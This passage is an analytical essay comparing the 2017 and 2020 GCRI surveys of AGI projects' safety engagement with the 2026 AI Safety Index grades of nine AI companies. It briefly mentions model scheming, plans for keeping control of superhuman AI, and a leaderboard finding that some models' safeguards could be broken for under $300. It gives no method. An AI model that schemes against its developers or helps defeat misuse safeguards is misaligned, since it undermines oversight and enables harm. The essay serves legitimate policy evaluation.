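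Only some of the links between projects are evidence of cooperation. Two projects with the same leader are closer to a single team, which reduces the number of competitors in the race model but does not show that the remaining ones trust each other. Researchers who move between rivals may spread good safety practice, but they also carry knowledge of who is ahead, which can make a close race more dangerous. Joint safety research between DeepMind and OpenAI is much better evidence of cooperation, because these were two of the four largest projects and both wanted to build AGI.

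Even in 2020 there were signs of less cooperation. The 39 projects that the new survey added had fewer links than those already known. Most did not publish their code, and many were private companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested that this could indicate a more competitive field. Part of the change came from searching in new places, so it may reflect projects that the first survey missed more than any shift in behaviour.

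The 2020 findings are a poor guide to how the leading developers of 2026 deal with one another, even though OpenAI, Google and Meta all had projects in the survey. The academic projects that supplied many of the links have fallen far behind, and the companies now leading are competing for customers and capital on a scale that no project in the survey approached. These companies appear to share an interest in slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all voiced support for pacing after Amodei's call. But a company gives up nothing by supporting the idea while its rivals keep going.

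## How many AGI projects addressed safety in 2017 and 2020

Race models explain why developers might neglect safety, but they contain no evidence that any did. Baum in 2017, and Fitzgerald and colleagues in 2020, looked for such evidence in what each AGI project had published about safety. Their surveys are now out of date, but they are still worth reading closely because they covered everyone the researchers could find, including people working alone at home. The 2020 survey also explains its assessment of each project separately, so readers can check the totals.

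### How the surveys found their projects

The first survey took several months and ran to 99 pages, according to de Neufville's *November Newsletter*. GCRI says it searched 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of conference proceedings, two online lists of projects, the web and Google Scholar. Most of these sources are more likely to turn up people who write papers. Of the 45 projects Baum found, 20 belonged at least partly to universities and only 11 to private companies.

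For the second survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. Of the 39 projects new to the second survey, 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader. The new projects belonged to a different kind of developer, mostly private companies (29 of the 39).

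To be counted, a project needed only some public activity in the past three years, which was a lenient rule. The activity did not have to show progress on AGI, since a project might do its research in private. Projects that had closed within the three years also stayed in the count. The 72 projects include the AI laboratory that Uber shut down in 2020; Brain2Bot, whose founder ran it only until 2019; and Astrum, whose founder had taken a job elsewhere and may have left it with no full-time staff. All three have an unknown position on safety, and there may have been nobody left to state one when the projects were reviewed.

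Another reason Fitzgerald and colleagues left out most deep-learning groups was that including them all would have dominated the results and shown only that there was a lot of deep learning. They also left out Google Brain, another Google laboratory, because it focused on narrow AI, although it had done some AGI work with DeepMind.

The surveys omit two organisations that worked on AGI safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, for a different reason: neither was building AGI. The surveys therefore measure only the attention that AGI developers paid to safety, which was less than the subject received overall.

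### Four codes for engagement on safety

Fitzgerald and colleagues gave each project one of four codes:

- **Active:** the project has dedicated efforts to address AGI safety.
- **Moderate:** it acknowledges safety issues but has no dedicated efforts.
- **Dismissive:** it argues that concerns about AGI safety are incorrect or misguided.
- **Unspecified:** public sources did not allow a judgment.

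The number of dismissive projects is a minimum, because a project that fitted more than one description received the more favourable code. Any dedicated safety effort made a project active, whatever else its members said, and a project that both acknowledged and rejected safety concerns was moderate. Richard Loosemore, who led a small company called Susaro, dismissed a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios as "logically incoherent", but Susaro counted as active because it also promised "an unprecedented degree of safety" in its systems. The founder of another company, Monad, wrote that nobody need think about safety if they create AGI properly. That company counted as moderate, on the reasoning that creating AGI properly must include designing it safely.

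The best-supported active projects had safety research or staff. GoodAI, a company in Prague, reported having a dedicated safety team, although it also wanted to develop safe AGI "as fast as possible". The LIDA project at the University of Memphis had published a paper on the difficulty of defining human ethics precisely enough to program. Big Mother, a British nonprofit that wanted the public to own its AGI, said its plan might take 50 to 100 years, or longer "if safety requires".

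Other projects received the same code for much less. Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company, received it for a slogan describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Cyc, a Texan project that dates from 1984 and supplies software with common-sense knowledge, received it because its commercial partner said that human experts could easily review the software's reasoning. On a strict reading of the appendix, only eight of the 18 active projects had safety research or a safety team. The other ten received the code mainly for what they said about their aims or design.

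Some of those statements are more confident than cautious. New Sapience said its "fully deterministic" approach was safer than other routes to AGI, and OpenCog thought AGI should be able to behave much more ethically than any human being. A project could therefore be active on safety because it believed it had already solved the problem.

The moderate code covers an even wider range. Charles Simon, the creator of Brain Simulator II, had devoted a chapter of his book *Will Computers Revolt?* to the threats from AGI, and he concluded that humanity had reason to proceed cautiously. Ilya Shishkin, who ran a Russian project called Binary Neurons Network, wrote that AI "is certainly unsafe" and would see through any attempt to instil something in it. His only hope was that AI would take pity on people and solve their problems. Shishkin is among the survey's clearest examples of a developer who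 accepts the risk and carries on anyway, yet "moderate" sounds more reassuring than the code given to someone who sincerely sees no danger.

Four projects were dismissive. One was HTM, led by Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, who wrote, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity." Eray Özkural, who led the Turkish project Omega, called the risk from AGI "comical" and a "schizophrenic delusion". Suzanne Gildert of Sanctuary AI, a Canadian company that hoped to build robots indistinguishable from people, thought more intelligence in the world would be good.

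The fourth, Cerenaut Research in Australia, had a more considered objection. It argued that groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might do more harm than good, because talk of distant catastrophes distracts the public from the damage AI is already doing. Even if that argument is wrong, it shows that Cerenaut cared about the effects of AI.

Fitzgerald and colleagues coded some projects as unspecified on safety even though the search had found related evidence, because they considered it too indirect. AIBrain's chief scientist, Steve Omohundro, had worked on AI safety before, but not for AIBrain. Andrew Ng, the former chief scientist of Baidu Research, had said that Baidu took safety and ethics seriously and that "fears about AI and killer robots are overblown", but he was not talking about AGI. Paul Rosenbloom, who led the Sigma project, had questioned whether superhuman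 general intelligence was even possible, but added that he had no particular expertise on the matter.

The coding was not always so strict. Facebook's CommAI project counted as moderate because Facebook had helped to found the Partnership on AI, which expresses concern about AI safety, even though CommAI itself showed no direct involvement. Microsoft was also a founding partner, but its research group remained unspecified. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that such coding is a matter of interpretation, and they invite readers to examine the data and judge for themselves. Another reader could easily code several projects differently.

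### The totals, and what to divide them by

Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their 2020 rules to three sets of projects: Baum's original 45, the larger set they by then knew had been active in 2017, and those active in 2020.

| Set of projects | Total | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified | Active, as share of all | Active, as share of those with a known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
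| 2017, Baum's original set | 45 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 26 | 29% | 68% |
| 2017, updated set | 70 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 39 | 23% | 52% |
| 2020 | 72 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 38 | 25% | 53% |

Each total for the original set is within two of the one Baum first published, because the rules for coding safety had not changed and Fitzgerald and colleagues corrected only two errors or oversights in his safety codes. One correction concerned Leabra, a brain-modelling project now at the University of California, Davis. Baum had overlooked a paper in which its researchers offered some first ideas for making brain-like AGI safer. The 2020 report describes Leabra as moderate in one place and active in another, and the totals include it as active.

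Engagement on safety was about the same in 2020 as in 2017, though whether it rose or fell depends on which 2017 figures one uses. The share of projects active on safety fell from 29% to 25% compared with Baum's original set, but rose from 23% to 25% compared with the updated set. The second comparison is fairer because it largely removes the effect of searching in new places, but the rise amounts to only two projects. The AI company Vicarious had moved from moderate to active, and Big Mother had started up. AIDEUS, a Russian project that had published safety research, had gone quiet.

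The difference is larger between the projects Baum had found in the first survey and those he had not. In 2020, 13 of the 33 projects that appear in both surveys (39%) were active on safety, compared with only five of the 39 that were new to the second survey (13%). The first survey therefore gave too favourable an impression of the field, since the developers who were easiest to find were also the most likely to have done something about safety. The second survey used only English search terms and probably missed more small projects than large ones, so a wider search might have lowered the share again.

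The share of AGI projects that addressed safety depends more on the choice of denominator than on the choice of year. The 18 projects that were active on safety made up 25% of all 72 projects, but 53% of the 34 whose position was known. Including moderate projects, which at least acknowledged the problem, raises these figures to 42% and 88%. The lower percentages depend on the assumption that projects with no known position were inactive, and the higher ones on the assumption that those projects resemble the rest, and neither assumption is safe.

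In 2020, four projects were dismissive of safety, which is 6% of the total and 12% of those with a known position. Even allowing for rules that kept this number low, only a small minority of developers publicly argued against precautions, so if neglect was common, most developers who neglected safety did not openly oppose it.

### Companies, universities and stated goals

In 2017, the abstract published by GCRI described academic projects as less likely than corporate ones to be active on safety. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought this was still true in 2020. They counted both active and moderate projects as engaged, and found that 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects (45%) were engaged, compared with five of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). The gap is too small to support a firm conclusion, because it would have reversed if one more of the 13 academic projects had been engaged.

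Separating the codes makes the claim look weaker still.

| Type of institution | Total | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies only | 42 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 19 |
| Universities only | 13 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Nonprofits only | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Government only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No institution | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Two types | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

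Universities had a larger share of projects coded as active on safety, 31% against 21% for companies. Companies led in overall engagement only because a larger share of their projects were coded as moderate, a code that a project could receive for a sentence on its website or a remark in an interview. All four projects coded as dismissive were at companies.

The academic projects also had better evidence behind their codes. All four active ones had published papers on safety, while only two of the nine active companies, DeepMind and GoodAI, had safety research or a safety team listed in their entries. This probably exaggerates the difference in effort, because publishing is part of an academic's job, while a company may do careful work that it never publishes. Still, the data are a poor basis for singling out universities as the more negligent group. Most projects of both kinds had no visible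 safety work.

Stated goals had a somewhat clearer connection with engagement with safety. Of the 20 projects whose only stated goal was to benefit humanity, 11 were active or moderate, compared with four of the 11 whose only stated goal was to advance knowledge and seven of the 18 with no stated goal. In the first group, 35% were active, compared with 27% in the second.

But three of the four projects that dismissed concerns about safety, HTM, Cerenaut and Sanctuary AI, also said they wanted to benefit people. Hawkins thought humanity's survival might depend on building intelligent machines, a belief that gives people a reason to build them quickly.

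GCRI's summary of the second survey sorts much of the field into three clusters: companies that want to benefit humanity and are active on safety, academic projects that want to advance knowledge and are not active on safety, and small private companies that have varied goals and are also not active on safety. The wider search revealed more of the third cluster than of the other two. This cluster was also the least likely to be reached by existing institutions, since a five-person start-up has neither a university review board nor a public relations department worried about its reputation.

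### What happens when larger projects count for more

Small and small-medium projects make up 53 of the 72 projects counted. Larger projects were more likely to be active on safety.

| Size (approximate full-time staff) | Total | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 5) | 30 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 19 | 13% |
| Small-medium (5–15) | 23 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 30% |
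| Medium (15–30) | 13 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 31% |
| Medium-large (30–50) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Large (50 or more) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50% |

The size categories also took account of funding, publications and other signs of scale, so the staff numbers are only a guide. If projects in the five categories had 2.5, 10, 22.5, 40 and 100 staff, from smallest to largest, then the 25% of projects that were active on safety employed roughly 38% of all staff. About 49% of staff worked for projects whose position on safety was unknown, 9% for moderate projects and 4% for dismissive ones.

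Weighting by size makes the result depend heavily on the four large projects. If they had only 50 staff each, the active share would be 35%. The more staff they had, the closer the share would come to 50%, because two of the four were active.

The two projects active on safety were DeepMind and OpenAI. They did safety research together, and both emphasized safety in their public statements. DeepMind described safety and ethics as "the highest priority", and OpenAI wrote on its website, "We will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI."

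Fitzgerald and colleagues could not identify a position on AGI safety for the other two, the brain-simulation projects in Lausanne. Blue Brain wanted to build detailed simulations of the mouse brain, which it said might benefit medicine, computing and robotics. The Human Brain Project, to which the European Commission had committed $1 billion over ten years, hoped to study diseases and reduce experiments on animals. It had also published a report that discussed restricting military uses of its openly published science. Its researchers had evidently thought about misuse, but the category Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned to the project reflects only its position on AGI safety.

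These two count as AGI projects because Fitzgerald and colleagues treat a computer emulation of a brain as a type of AGI. That definition is reasonable, but a neuroscientist simulating a mouse brain may not consider the work AGI, and may have had little reason to publish a position on AGI safety. Without the two Lausanne projects, the share of staff at projects active on safety rises from 38% to 47% in the rough calculation, and every remaining large project was active.

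Medium-large projects were also split on safety. Vicarious, in San Francisco, discussed safety at length on its website and promised to address many safety issues as it developed its products. Microsoft's AI research group had more than 100 researchers, though much of their work had little to do with AGI. The group paid close attention to aircraft safety, but its position on AGI safety was unspecified.

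The field therefore looks more attentive to safety when projects are weighted by size, and larger projects were probably more capable of building something dangerous. But a project received the same code whether it had one person working on safety or a hundred. The 38% is the share of staff whose employer did something about safety, and the share who worked on safety themselves must have been far smaller. A project's size also doesn't show whether its safety work kept up with its other research.

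### The verdict in 2020, and the lack of a recent count

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that a "clear majority" of projects had no identifiable engagement on safety. They were presumably referring to the 38 unspecified projects, which are a narrow majority of 53%. The 54 projects (75%) for which they found no dedicated safety effort would have been a better figure to cite. That count includes the moderate and dismissive projects as well as the unspecified ones.

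The executive summary makes a stronger claim, that most projects "are not adequately addressing AGI safety issues". The codes cannot support this by themselves, because they record whether a project made an effort but set no standard for adequate effort. How much effort is adequate depends on how dangerous each project was, which the survey did not try to measure.

The rise of private companies worried Fitzgerald and colleagues more than any change in the safety codes, because they feared that companies would put profit ahead of safety and the public interest. Between 2017 and 2020 the number of projects based at least partly in private companies rose from 32 to 39, while the number based in universities fell from 21 to 15. Although 45 projects belonged at least partly to companies, only three gave profit as a goal, and three corporate projects explicitly rejected it. Fitzgerald and colleagues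 suspected that more than three projects had profit as a goal.

They were more hopeful about universities, where they thought suitable training might make AGI safety manageable. For future research, they recommended interviewing developers, which could reveal safety work and indifference to safety that had not been made public.

No later survey seems to have covered the whole field, so the 2020 figures may be the latest of their kind. Repeating the survey in 2026 would be much harder. The rule about deep learning would need rewriting. Anthropic would be hard to classify even under the old wording because it prefers the term "powerful AI", although the survey also included projects that sought human-level intelligence or superintelligence under another name. Open-weight models have also made small projects so easy to start that a complete list might include thousands.

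## How the leading AI companies are rated on safety now

The 2020 survey recorded whether a project made any effort on safety, but not whether the effort was good enough. Newer ratings judge quality, but only for a few large companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reached its fourth edition in July, grades nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. None earned higher than a C+, and three failed.

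The institute picked the companies mainly by how their models ranked in April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek although none of its models was then in the top ten. Moonshot, one of the strongest developers, has no grade. Artificial Analysis ranked it fifth in September.

### How a company gets its grade

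The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, which it sorted into six domains:

- Risk assessment (six indicators): how companies test their models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders check the tests.
- Current harms (nine): results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (four): the quality of the published documents on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
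- Existential safety (four): plans, monitoring and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (four): legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (ten): disclosure, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation.

Most of the evidence was public, such as research papers, company policies and news reports. The institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey. Seven reviewers from AI research and governance read the evidence and gave the companies letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. Each reviewer could weigh the indicators within a domain freely. A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six domain scores. The four indicators on existential safety therefore together count as much as the ten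 on information sharing.

The numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades. Letters correspond to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where B is 3.0, C+ is 2.3, C is 2.0, D− is 0.7 and F is 0. The published letters fit a rule that a company gets a letter only if its score reaches that letter's value. If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter instead, Anthropic would have a B− and only Mistral would have failed. OpenAI fell 0.02 short of a C+, and the report gives it a C in the table but a C+ in the text.

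### The grades of July 2026

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
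| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Existential safety is the domain that bears most directly on AGI, and every company received its lowest or joint lowest grade there. The report's key findings give C− as the highest grade in this domain, but no company in the table scores above D+. The table is probably right, because the chapter on the individual domains gives the same grades.

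On the reviewers' grading sheet, a D in this domain means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans, and an F means no credible strategy or one that increases the danger. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those three scored above the rest because of their research and support for outside researchers. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman began a list of publications that might help avert large-scale risks, and the institute extended it to May 2026. It contains 127 publications since 2023. Anthropic produced 46 of them, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta nine and Alibaba Cloud four. The other four companies produced none.

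The grades for the top three are arguably harsh. In April 2025 Google DeepMind's safety team published a detailed technical report on preventing severe harm from AGI. To defend against an AI with the wrong aims, it proposed training the model well and limiting what the model could do if training failed. The institute distinguishes between strategies that a company's leaders have declared and proposals from the company's researchers, but many readers would see the outline of a strategy in the report.

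Some of the reviewers' technical objections are also open to dispute. One reviewer argued against relying on interpretability research, which tries to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". Detection alone does not prevent harm, but a company that detects a dangerous aim can refuse to release the model. The comments on the same domain also include a complaint that alignment, the effort to give AI the aims its developers intend, may already work "too well", since models flatter users and comply with malicious requests. Many alignment researchers would call that behaviour a failure of alignment.

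The leading companies' other weaknesses are less a matter of technical opinion. No company ran controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had independent outsiders review its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished only after the model had been broadly used within the company, which leaves that period largely unexamined. The safety frameworks rarely set numerical limits, and several of the companies have weakened their pause commitments. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisers, although a board committee can reverse decisions. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a release against executives' wishes.

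The overall score also covers matters that have little to do with losing control of AGI. Anthropic came first, although the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements". *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes a reported link between Anthropic's technology and an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know how the military had used the system. The reported link raises a serious question about Anthropic's conduct, but the answer would reveal little about how carefully the company would handle an AGI.

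Averaging the numerical values of only the letter grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety gives a rough score for AGI alone. Anthropic gets 2.1, OpenAI 2.0, Google DeepMind 1.8 and Meta 1.0. xAI moves up from seventh place to fifth with 0.6, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud at 0.2, while DeepSeek and Mistral get zero. The top four stay in the same order, and the gap between them and the other companies remains.

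### Changes since the first edition

The first edition appeared in November 2024 and covered six companies, according to the Future of Life Institute. Others followed in July and December 2025. Anthropic led again in July 2026 with a C+, which was also the highest grade in December 2025.

Between December and July, Meta rose from D to D+. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Z.ai from D to D−, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud kept their grades, and Mistral was newly added.

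A company's grade can fall without the company becoming less careful. The July edition kept 35 indicators from December and added two, on serious incidents and military use, which could both lower the score for current harms. One new reviewer, Robert Trager, joined the panel. DeepSeek's fall is the hardest to attribute to its conduct, because the grading sheets describe its staff as slightly more willing to discuss AI risk in public. Perhaps the reviewers expected more from every company as models became more capable.

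Meta's rise has a clearer cause. In April 2026 it published a new version of its safety framework, which for the first time treats loss of control as a category of risk. Reviewers also noticed a change in attitude after Meta reorganised its AI leadership in 2025. Meta still received an F for existential safety.

### Why xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed

xAI is the most important of the three failures because its models are the most capable. DeepSeek and Mistral were both absent from the seven companies that led Artificial Analysis's ranking in September, but SpaceXAI, as the Center for AI Safety now calls the maker of the Grok models, was fourth.

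xAI's safety framework of August 2025 sets numerical thresholds for a few critical risks, which most better-graded companies had not done. But it names nobody with authority to decide what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and it has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release. Reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, which included no data on whether its models could do AI research. The institute found no plan for monitoring models inside the company and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

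It received an F for current harms because of reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. It did slightly better on disclosure, as it had published some of the standing instructions for its models and signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. But for the first time since the index began, it did not answer the institute's survey.

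The White House accord may bring some improvement if SpaceX's signature covers the AI company. The accord requires a safety team and an outside auditor, which would fill gaps the reviewers identified, although a team formed to meet a deadline could be very small.

DeepSeek had no safety framework, no published plan for monitoring its models internally and no publications on the institute's list. It had not signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that companies announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It had signed Chinese industry commitments on security and safety, but reviewers thought these were too generic to earn much credit.

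It is hard to tell what DeepSeek's leaders think. Reuters, which the institute cites, reported that Beijing told the company not to speak to the media without approval, so its silence may not be voluntary. One of its researchers, Chen Deli, did express pessimism about AI's effects on society and employment at a state-backed conference. DeepSeek also helps outside researchers more than its grade suggests, by releasing copies of its models from intermediate stages of training. The institute graded the company on its V3.2 model. DeepSeek has since released V4, but a stronger model without a published framework would hardly improve its position.

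Mistral came last. It signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to publish a safety framework, but had not published one by June 2026. It scored poorly on safety benchmarks and had no publications on the institute's list. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the newspaper *Le Monde* in February that warnings of extreme risks are often "distraction tactics". He thinks some large companies exaggerate the danger to obtain rules that would shut out smaller competitors. They may have that motive, but the danger could still be real, and a smaller competitor like Mistral has a commercial interest in lighter rules.

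In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the institute's approach to the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add the controls that suit them. It also warned against letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone: "Open, independently scrutinized models are the check on that concentration of power."

The complaint is fair about at least one of the 37 indicators, which covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by further training. A developer that releases its weights can hardly do that. But the institute also gives open-weight companies credit for letting outside researchers study their models closely. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud release weights too, and their scores were more than twice Mistral's.

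A company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework or test a model first. Testing matters more for open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a newer comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents, in which open-weight models did worst. A bank that uses Mistral's models may well add good controls, but someone who downloads the same model to misuse it will not.

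### What other measures add

The index relies heavily on documents, so tests of the models themselves are a useful check. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

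These results agree with the index about Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but differ sharply about Google DeepMind. In the index, Google DeepMind's overall score is three times xAI's, and it received a C+ for risk assessment while xAI received a D−. Yet an attacker could defeat either company's safeguards for the price of a cheap phone. A company can write a good framework and test for the right dangers while leaving its product easy to misuse. FAR.AI tested only protection against misuse, so its results don't show whether any of the four companies could lose control of a future system.

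FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that at least one developer already uses in its products. This makes it harder for a company to argue that the precautions are too expensive (the "burden" in the Hand formula), because a rival has already shown that it can bear the cost.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced a different test, which measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and whether the refusals hold when users try common tricks. If the test counted only failures to refuse, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. Like FAR.AI's leaderboard, it measures how a product behaves, not how careful the organisation behind it is.

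SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, is a less independent check. It updated its ratings in July 2026, but it also supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the index's domain on frameworks. The institute's reviewers did their own grading, so their grades could still differ from SaferAI's ratings, but any agreement may be partly due to the shared evidence.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much developers disclose, not how careful they are. Disclosure helps others find faults, but a company could earn a high score by candidly describing poor precautions.

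### The nine companies under the 2020 codes

Applying the four codes of the 2020 survey to the nine companies, with the evidence in the institute's grading sheets, gives these results:

| Company | Code | Main evidence | Own safety framework | Existential safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Active | Several safety research teams; 46 publications | Yes | D+ |
| OpenAI | Active | Several safety research teams; 28 publications; $7.5 million for outside alignment research | Yes | D+ |
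| Google DeepMind | Active | Safety research team; 40 publications; technical report on AGI safety | Yes | D |
| Meta | Active | Team for preparedness and alignment; nine publications | Yes | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Active | Dedicated safety teams; four publications | No | F |
| Z.ai | Active | Safety team of at least ten; internal rules on scheming by models | No | F |
| xAI | Moderate | Safety framework; public warnings by Musk | Yes | F |
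| DeepSeek | Moderate | Chinese industry commitments on safety | No | F |
| Mistral | Moderate | Seoul commitments, despite its chief executive's scepticism | No | F |

The first four are easy to classify. Alibaba Cloud's leaders rarely mention extreme risks, but it has four publications, more than the brain-modelling project Leabra needed to count as active in 2020.

Z.ai is harder to rate. Its safety team mostly works on immediate problems, such as users trying to get around a model's restrictions. But the company told the institute that its rules for using models internally also cover scheming, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developer's. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, has signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. A reader who wanted published research would probably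 rate Z.ai as moderate.

xAI could move in the other direction. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, which is enough for a moderate code, and someone who regards a published framework as a dedicated effort would make the company active.

DeepSeek's safety rating depends on which precedent one follows. Signing industry commitments is similar to helping found the Partnership on AI. In 2020, Facebook's project was rated moderate because Facebook had helped found the partnership, but Microsoft's was left unspecified even though Microsoft had done the same.

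Mistral's rating of moderate shows how generous the 2020 rules are. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called the discussion of existential risk ill-defined and short of scientific evidence, and the company would be rated dismissive on his statements alone. But Mistral also signed commitments to assess and manage severe risks, and the rules rate a project as moderate if it both acknowledges and rejects the concern.

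All nine companies therefore count as at least moderate, and six as active. In the 2020 survey, only 42% of projects were at least moderate and 25% were active. The difference is poor evidence that the field has improved, because the 2020 figures include dozens of tiny projects and these nine are all large. Half of the large projects in 2020 were already active.

Fewer of the same companies pass as the tests get stricter. Five of the nine have published their own safety framework, and four have both a framework and at least one publication on the institute's list. None has what the institute would accept as an explicit public strategy for keeping AGI under control, although Z.ai says it has an internal one. None has published a numerical limit on the risk that its control methods might fail.

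The share of developers that count as careful can range from 100% to zero, depending on what a company has to do to qualify. The 2020 codes still separate companies that do something about safety from those that do nothing, but they are of little use for comparing the leading companies, which all now do something. A company can also be active on safety and still fail a test of whether its plans are credible.

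### Objections to the index

The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is not neutral. It campaigns on AI, and its website promotes the index alongside a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". In its summary of the index, it says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Axios points out that several reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have significant concerns about advanced AI. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

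Two of the indicators also measure cooperation with the institute. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence. Peng is the only company leader who had signed it. Declining to support a publisher's campaign is weak evidence of carelessness, so the index would be more credible without the second indicator.

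The effect on the ranking is small, however. Both indicators belong to the domain on information sharing. Averaging the letter grades from only the other five domains leaves the companies in the same order, except that Alibaba Cloud overtakes Z.ai, which had led it by 0.01.

The institute says in its defence that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and gave them a written scale. It also publishes the evidence they read. It accepts that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments. Shared worries about AI would probably do more to lower all the grades than to favour one company over another. Someone who thinks the danger is small could reasonably raise every grade for existential safety, but would still have to explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised.

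A more technical problem is that reviewers set their own weights. One might give the most weight to a company's research and another to its plans. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. It replies that experts need discretion to emphasise what matters most, but admits that this conflicts with consistency.

One reviewer who raises one grade by a full letter adds at least 1/42, or about 0.024, to a company's overall score, since there are six domains and at most seven reviewers. That would be roughly enough to lift OpenAI from C to C+. But Meta trails Google DeepMind by 0.69, and closing that gap would take 17 such changes even if only four reviewers had graded each domain. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, but the gap between the top three and the rest is unlikely to be an artifact of weighting.

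A deeper problem is that the institute, like Fitzgerald and colleagues in 2020, mostly sees what companies choose to show. It acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The survey makes this worse. The five companies that answered it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) rank above the four that did not. Careful companies may be more willing to respond, or responding may raise a company's grade by giving reviewers something to credit. Z.ai's answers, for instance, are the only evidence in the grading sheets that the company monitors its own use of its models. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the higher response rate "shows that they care", but companies might also respond to improve their grades.

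Chinese companies have a particular reason to disclose less voluntarily, since the state already requires a good deal of them. They must register algorithms, assess security before offering a service, label AI-generated content and report certain incidents to the authorities. Penalties can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A company that files such reports with a regulator may see little point in also publishing them.

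The grades for current harms, which depend more on tests and incidents than on voluntary disclosure, lend this objection some support. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a C− in that category, above Meta's D− and xAI's F. The institute also gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek identical recommendations, which suggests that the panel knew too little to tell them apart on many points.

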